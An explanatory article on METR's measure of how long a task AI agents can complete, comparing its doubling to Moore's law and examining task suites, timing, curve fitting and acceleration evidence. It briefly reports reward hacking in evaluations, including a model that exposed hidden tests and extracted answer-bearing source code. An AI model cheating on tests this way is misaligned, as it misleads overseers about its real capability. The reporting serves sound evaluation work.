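# Moore's Law for AI Agents: What Drives Their Improvement and Whether It Can Continue

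## What are Moore's law and an AI agent?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The comparison comes from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. On 19 March 2025, METR announced that the length of task AI systems can do was doubling about every seven months, and called this a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since lowered the estimated doubling time to about 3.6 months.

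### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which are single pieces of silicon carrying many electronic components. Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because the price of the silicon and its package is spread over more of them. But more complex circuits are more likely to come out of the factory defective, so past some size the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest size at 50 components per circuit and wrote that it had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components per circuit by 1975.

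Moore based this prediction on a line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of the chip.

The forecast held up anyway. Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, explained why in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) by splitting the growth since 1959 into factors. The number of components on a chip had doubled every year for 16 years, an increase of about 65,000-fold. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that used less of the surface for wiring and insulation and more for working components.

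Moore expected chip area and line width to keep improving as before, but he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips were already close to the densest practical layout. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This revised rate is what people usually mean by Moore's law today.

The Intel 4004 of 1971 held 2,300 transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. The Rubin processor, which the chipmaker NVIDIA designed for running AI agents, has 336 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon in one package. That is about 146 million times as many, which takes a little over 27 doublings in 55 years, or about one every two years.

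No principle of physics fixes that rate. Moore extrapolated it from manufacturing data, and in both papers he said that whether the trend continued would depend on engineering effort and on whether that effort would be profitable. Carver Mead coined the name "Moore's law", and the industry then adopted the forecast as a target, which helped make it come true. Mollick (2006) found it curious that the law was known as a stable measure, since Moore himself changed the rate after ten years.

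### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a quantity doubles every *d* months. A year contains 12/*d* doublings, so the quantity grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

A quantity that doubles every 24 months, as in Moore's law, grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year (2^0.5). One that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year (2^1.71), and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 10 (2^3.33). These differences compound, so they become much larger over several years.

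| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 5.7 times | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times | 1.9 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100,000 times | 1 year |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over any given period. Nearly halving it, from 7 months to 3.6, raises growth from about 3.3-fold to about 10-fold a year.

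The last column shows why a large error in the level has only a small effect on the dates forecast from an exponential trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post for general readers, says that if all its measurements of task length were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which agents reach any given length would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, and 3.32 times 7 months is 23 months. An error in the doubling time affects the forecast much more, because it compounds.

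Charts of such trends nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis. If the quantity starts at *N*₀, then after *t* months it stands at *N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ *N* = log₂ *N*₀ + *t*/*d*,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. A logarithmic axis places each value at a height given by its logarithm, so every doubling takes up the same height: the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking. On an ordinary axis the same data would lie almost flat along the bottom and then shoot up at the end, whether or not the pace had changed. The drawback of the logarithmic version is that large misses look small. A point that sits one doubling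 above the line is off by a factor of two.

### One task, step by step

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, a developer needs software that turns some of its text into actions and feeds the results back to it. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in the documentation for its coding agent. A programmer types a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of program code. The tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of the available tools, and the model replies with a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the output (three failures) to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The model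 then replies with a command to read two files, the code and its tests, and the scaffold adds their contents too. Using the error messages and the code, the model replies with an edit to auth.ts and a command to run the tests again. All three now pass. The model's fourth reply contains no command, only a message telling the programmer that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends.

The model produced text four times in this example, and the scaffold did everything else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the full METR paper behind the March 2025 announcement, treats an agent as a model plus a scaffold. A test score therefore measures the two together, and changing either can change the score.

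The loop also gives the agent a chance to recover from mistakes. If the edit had been wrong, the new error messages would have gone back to the model, which could have tried something else. Kwa and colleagues think agents now manage longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to mistakes, and also because they reason and use tools better.

Each pass through the loop adds to the text that the model has to process. In a task much longer than the example, this text can fill the model's context window, which is the maximum amount it can handle at once. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent might fill the window by making hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request. The scaffold usually replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length, but Anthropic warns its users that detailed instructions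 from early in a session can get lost this way. A day-long task is therefore harder for an agent than the same number of steps split into separate short tasks.

### Training a model and running it

Developers train the models inside agents in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, which is how it picks up much of its knowledge of language, facts and code. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

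Programming is a convenient source of these scores. In the auth.ts task, the tests that showed the agent had finished could also score thousands of practice attempts without a person watching. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that answers in programming and mathematics are easy to verify automatically, which makes both fields natural targets for reinforcement learning. Progress in these fields may therefore be faster than in work that is harder to check.

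Both stages use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model before anyone uses it. Inference compute is the computation used to run the trained model on a task, so every new task requires more of it. A chatbot needs little inference compute to answer a question in one reply, but an agent needs more because it runs the model again on each pass through its loop.

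Developers partly control how much inference compute an agent can use. Anthropic's software lets them limit the number of passes, cap the spending in dollars, or set how much reasoning the model does at each step. A limit of two passes would have stopped the auth.ts job before the edit. So whether an agent is reported as able to do a task depends partly on the budget it was given.

### What a "Moore's law for AI agents" claims

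Moore counted components on a chip, while METR's researchers measure AI agents by the time skilled people take to do the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, where length means human working time and not the agent's running time. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia is a one-minute task. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, took people 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs much faster on a graphics processor is an eight-hour task.

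Kwa and colleagues put the best models of early 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. They found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and this regular doubling is the basis for the comparison with Moore's law.

Like Moore, they also looked ahead, and calculated that if the trend continued, agents would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, this would take four and a half years, ending in the second half of 2029. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take a little over two years. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an explainer for the general public, shows how quickly the choice of rate begins to matter. In its March 2026 version, the seven-month trend puts agents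 at eight-hour tasks in 2027, but the opening lines say that agents can already do tasks of over fourteen hours.

The phrase raises three questions. One is whether the trend is real, which depends on how well the tests measure what agents can do and whether gains in the tests carry over to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues raise this doubt about their own tests, noting that computers score all of the tasks, most of the tasks need far less background knowledge than a job in the middle of a larger project, and agents do worse on the messier ones.

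A chart of time horizon against release date does not show what causes the trend, because the passage of time does not improve a model. Developers must be increasing or improving something, such as training compute, algorithms, reinforcement learning, the length of the runs they pay for, or the help they get from AI in their own research.

A good answer to the first question does not settle whether the trend will last. In 1975, Moore had sixteen years of growth that fitted a straight line reasonably well, and the line showed no sign of a slowdown. He predicted one because he had separated the growth into three contributions and found that the largest had almost run out.

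## How is the length of task an agent can do measured?

METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the human times. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025, and *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, kept it and enlarged the set of tasks.

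### The tasks

The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 take people between one and thirty seconds, and each is a single step, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. METR wrote these to measure old models, because GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute. Another 97 tasks take people from one minute to about 30 hours and come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In one nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended problems in machine learning research, and count as eight hours each.

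Each task consists of written instructions, any files the agent needs, and a program that scores the result. Many benchmark makers choose tasks because they are hard for AI, but Kwa and colleagues did not select HCAST tasks this way. Selecting tasks that current models fail would make the models look weaker relative to people than they are.

Many tasks are variants of one another. Making a 3-by-3 crossword and making a 5-by-5 one belong to the same family, and an agent that can do one can probably do the other. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. In a family of four, each task counts half as much as a task on its own, so the family counts as two tasks.

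A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest measurements, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

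For Time Horizon 1.1, METR revised 53 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Mainly because of these changes, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A time horizon therefore depends on the task suite, and two horizons are comparable only if they were measured on the same one.

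### Timing people

METR paid professionals to attempt most of the longer tasks and timed their attempts. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same software environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

About 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks produced 286 usable successes. METR sets the failures aside and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale, on which two hours is halfway between one and four.

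RE-Bench tasks have no natural finishing point because METR asked people to get the best score they could. METR set the length of each task at eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

If nobody attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Kwa and colleagues relied on such estimates for 21 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that 29% of the tasks in the 228-task suite have estimated times.

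### Running the agents

METR first tries the model in one or more scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks, and fixes any trivial faults that would stop it from working. It then runs the agent several times on every task in the suite, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

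METR then converts every score into a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark represents human performance, so an agent that gets most of the way there still fails. Some agents find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

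The scaffold affects the result, though usually less than the choice of tasks. When METR moved to new software for running its tests, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. Of the five models METR compared in this way, only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates under the two systems.

### From results to a time horizon

METR now has a human time *t* for each task, in minutes, and a record of the agent's passes and failures. It assumes that the agent's probability of success, *p*, depends on *t* as follows:

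ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. At a success rate of 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386.

The number *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. If you plot *p* against the logarithm of *t*, you get an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. For each agent separately, METR finds the values of *a* and *b* that make that agent's actual passes and failures most probable. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so nothing in it forces horizons to grow exponentially over time.

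To get the 50% horizon, set the log-odds to zero. Then *b* log₂ *t* = *a*, so

*t*₅₀ = 2^(*a*/*b*).

For the 80% horizon, set the log-odds to 1.386. Then log₂ *t* = (*a* − 1.386)/*b*, so

*t*₈₀ = 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*) = *t*₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/*b*).

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in Time Horizon 1.1. If *b* is 0.6, a round number chosen for illustration, the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.386/0.6), or about 4.96. That makes it 320/4.96, or about 65 minutes. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

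The same two numbers give a predicted success rate for a task of any length. Here *a* is 0.6 × log₂ 320, or about 5.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 97% |
| 65 minutes | 80% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 41% |
| 16 hours | 28% |

People who want to rely on an agent might prefer to know its 99% horizon, which in this example would be only about a minute and a half. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

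METR tests how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite by randomly resampling the data thousands of times and fitting the curve again each time. It resamples the task families first, then the tasks within them, then the runs. For Claude Opus 4.5, 95% of the results fell between 170 and 729 minutes. This range is wide, but the errors for different models tend to go in the same direction. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon.

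### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours measure human working time, so an agent with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily run for five hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less information.

An agent can succeed at tasks longer than its horizon and fail at shorter ones. The agent in the table above has a horizon of a little over five hours, but it succeeds at more than a quarter of 16-hour tasks and fails about a fifth of the time on tasks of about an hour.

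Nearly all the tasks are in software and related fields, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day's work in any profession, or that it could replace some fraction of workers. The people METR timed were also new to each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project might have been much quicker.

An agent's 50% success rate at its horizon length comes partly from tasks it always completes or always fails, and partly from tasks where its results vary between runs. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs across all the agents and tasks in METR's data, and found that in 83% of the sets, the runs all succeeded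 or all failed. That figure would be only about 60% if each run were an independent draw with the probability given by the curve. So when an agent fails at a task, running it again will often not help.

### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

The method makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, and overall they are. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate. That is stronger than the average correlation between two models' results, which was 0.73.

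But METR's formula also treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods common in educational testing. In a school exam, a question that only the best students get right is a hard question, however long it takes to answer. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task for AI in a similar way, from which systems succeeded at it. They then related difficulty to human time through a curve *f* that can bend but can never go down:

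ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* *f*(log₂ *t*).

If *f* is a straight line, this reduces to METR's formula, except that *b* is the same for every system. (Using the same *b* for all of them had already proved slightly better at predicting results than METR's usual approach.)

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

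To check that the bend was not just a result of fitting a more flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems in the middle of METR's chart, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes (roughly the generation of GPT-4), and some of the new estimates for these systems lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The straight and bent curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction has little effect on the chart's most recent points.

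Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model gives each system an ability score, *a*, as well as a horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than the model's own horizons were. This suggests that METR's chart is a good scale of ability on these tasks, and that the weaker step is converting ability into minutes of human work.

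### How accurate are the human times?

METR's calculation treats the length of each task as an exact number, but the lengths are quite uncertain. Alexander Barry's note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), compared different people's times on the same tasks, and researchers' estimates with measured times. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of his best estimate of the true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimates at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32.

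For example, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reports that METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

Random errors like these probably make the horizons of the strongest agents too long, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated. Using one method, Barry estimated that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder method, which counts every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

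Ignoring failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six, but METR's average includes only the people who finished. abstractapplic imagines one task that takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes from 1 to 100. If both get a measured time, the two times will be about the same, because the people who would have needed several days on the second task are left out of the average.

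*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis in November 2026 to see how much these problems matter. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Treating each human time as uncertain widened the confidence intervals by 14%, a modest change given how wide they already were. A systematic error would matter more. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) could then really be a little over two hours, or more than twelve.

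The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, which moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have, so METR would have recorded the hard tasks as too short relative to the easy ones. Growth in horizons would then look slower than it really is. The public data can't be used to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

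### Too few long tasks

A good estimate of an agent's time horizon requires many tasks that the agent sometimes fails, and METR has been running out of such tasks for the strongest agents. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured human completion times, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had so few tasks the model could not do that the data barely constrain the task length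 at which its success rate would fall to half.

When the long tasks provide so little information, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and even on how the agent does on very easy tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. A steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so fitting them flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this performance was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

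Barry also tried about a dozen other reasonable ways of fitting the data. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% one, because both come from the same two numbers, *a* and *b*. As a result, an agent's 80% horizon can go down when it gets better at tasks that it passes only a fifth of the time, as Thomas Kwa points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026).

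A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did very well. Barry thinks the drop probably just shows how noisy an estimate from so few tasks can be, rather than that the model had seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks.

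METR corrected one mistake in the calculation in March 2026. A penalty in the fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too flat, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

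Making more long tasks would help, but it is expensive. In a comment on abstractapplic's post, Kwa said that METR had spent more than $150,000 and had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars. Timing people also costs more as tasks get longer. Four attempts at a 30-hour task take up to 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts may fail.

METR has since built a harder suite, which Kinniment and colleagues used for their November 2026 results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), it includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates. The longer tasks let METR measure stronger agents, but the results rely more on estimated times, which Barry found to be the least accurate.

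For still longer tasks, human time may stop being a useful measure of difficulty. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully split the debugging of a single failing test, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them in parallel. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of one person's working time.

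If Cotra is even partly right, the curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted could flatten again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will stay straight for longer tasks. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability would produce a very large jump in the time horizon.

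## How fast have agents improved, and is the pace rising?

The longest time horizon of any public model grew from about 2 seconds in 2019 to about 27 hours in November 2026. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Changes to METR's tasks explain part of this speedup, but much of it also appears when only the old tasks are counted.

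### From two seconds to 27 hours

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's results. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for Time Horizon 1.1, because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold, so the record on the newer suite begins with GPT-4.

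| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
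| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Only the last row includes METR's March 2026 correction. Two days after the correction, Cotra put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours.

The growth was uneven. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon as the March version, and GPT-4o reached only 5 minutes the following May. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, a 12-fold increase. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that, another 12-fold increase.

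For several months after that, METR had no reliable figure for the strongest models. Its suite could not measure horizons above 16 hours, and its page of latest results listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without a horizon. Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs, because counting them as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes.

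In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Faisal reports a looser claim from the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, because an agent with that horizon completes about 42% of 40-hour tasks if success falls with task length as gradually as in the worked example for Claude Opus 4.5.

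November's 27 hours can't simply be added to the table, because it comes from different tasks than February's 12 hours. Comparing them directly would give a little over one doubling in nine months, which looks like a return to the old, slow pace. Even a much smaller change to the task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already included 27 hours. To measure a growth rate, METR needs several models' results on the same tasks.

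### The doubling time, and how much of the change comes from new tasks

In January 2026 METR fitted the trend over three periods, using both the original suite and the new one. The numbers in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth on the 1.1 suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days [162–223] | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days [129–211] | 131 days [107–161] | 6.9 times |
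| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though the figure is closer to six and a half. The first row could hardly have changed, because METR had to use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both columns.

In the column for the original suite, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 with the same tasks, so new tasks cannot explain that fall. In the 2023 row, the tasks change but the models are mostly the same. The doubling time there falls from 165 days to 131 because the new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, making the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

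The two effects are easier to compare as doublings per year. The long-run doubling time of 196 days is about 1.9 doublings a year. Since 2024, the doubling time has been 109 days on the old tasks, or about 3.4 doublings a year, and 89 days with the new tasks, or about 4.1. So the pace since 2024 exceeds the long-run pace by about 2.3 doublings a year, and about 1.5 of these appear on the old tasks. By this calculation, roughly two-thirds of the speed-up comes from newer models and one-third from new tasks. For the period from 2023, the same calculation attributes about 60% to the new tasks.

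The figures for 2024 onwards are the least certain. They cover less than two years of releases, METR gives no interval for them, and the period starts near the end of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Starting there makes the trend line steeper than it would be if it included the slow months before.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is far shorter than the original seven months, but almost the same as the 109 days METR had already found on its original suite for models from 2024 on, and longer than the 89 days on the 1.1 suite. The horizon data therefore support a shift to a faster pace around 2024. They do not clearly show that the pace has kept rising since then, although a further rise is hard to rule out because the tasks changed again.

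### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A shorter recent doubling time could be noise, so one test for acceleration is whether a curve that bends upwards on a log scale would have predicted new models better than a straight line. In March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted its horizons much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI ran a broader test in April 2026, with another year of models, and found strong evidence of acceleration.

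Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code

For each measure, it fitted only the early data with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the next six months, added one more model to the early data, and repeated the process. This penalises a flexible curve that follows past data closely but predicts badly.

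On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines rather than a single straight one. One line was for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the other was for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times faster. Epoch AI found similar results whether it used only record-setting models, all the main numbered releases, or the best score available on each day, so the result does not depend on companies releasing models more often.

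A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI thinks developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break in the trend.

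The test gave weaker evidence about the kind of acceleration, because several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The difference matters a lot for forecasts, since the two lines describe a single change to a faster but steady pace, while the other curves keep getting steeper. METR's estimate of 3.6 months, published seven months later, fits the two lines better than the other curves.

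All three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. There is less evidence for other kinds of work. In follow-up work in 2025, METR compared several domains and found similar exponential trends, but with horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. A field whose horizons are a hundred times shorter would be about two years behind if they doubled every 3.6 months, and almost four years behind if they doubled every seven months.

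### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has the advantage that it does not depend on METR's tasks or on anyone's estimate of how long they take people. Like the model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data, it comes from item-response theory. Each AI model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score *p* depends on the gap between them:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k*(*C* − *D*).

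The number *k* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks. A single scale can therefore cover both GPT-3.5 and current systems, even though any benchmark easy enough to measure GPT-3.5 is too easy to measure current systems.

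The ECI's units are arbitrary, because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 but could have chosen any other two numbers. It therefore makes no sense to say that a model scoring 150 is 15% more capable than one scoring 130, or to calculate a doubling time. Steady progress on the ECI means gaining a fixed number of points per year, and progress twice as fast means gaining twice as many. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off, since the index can include far more benchmarks than METR's chart, but its units are harder to interpret than hours of work.

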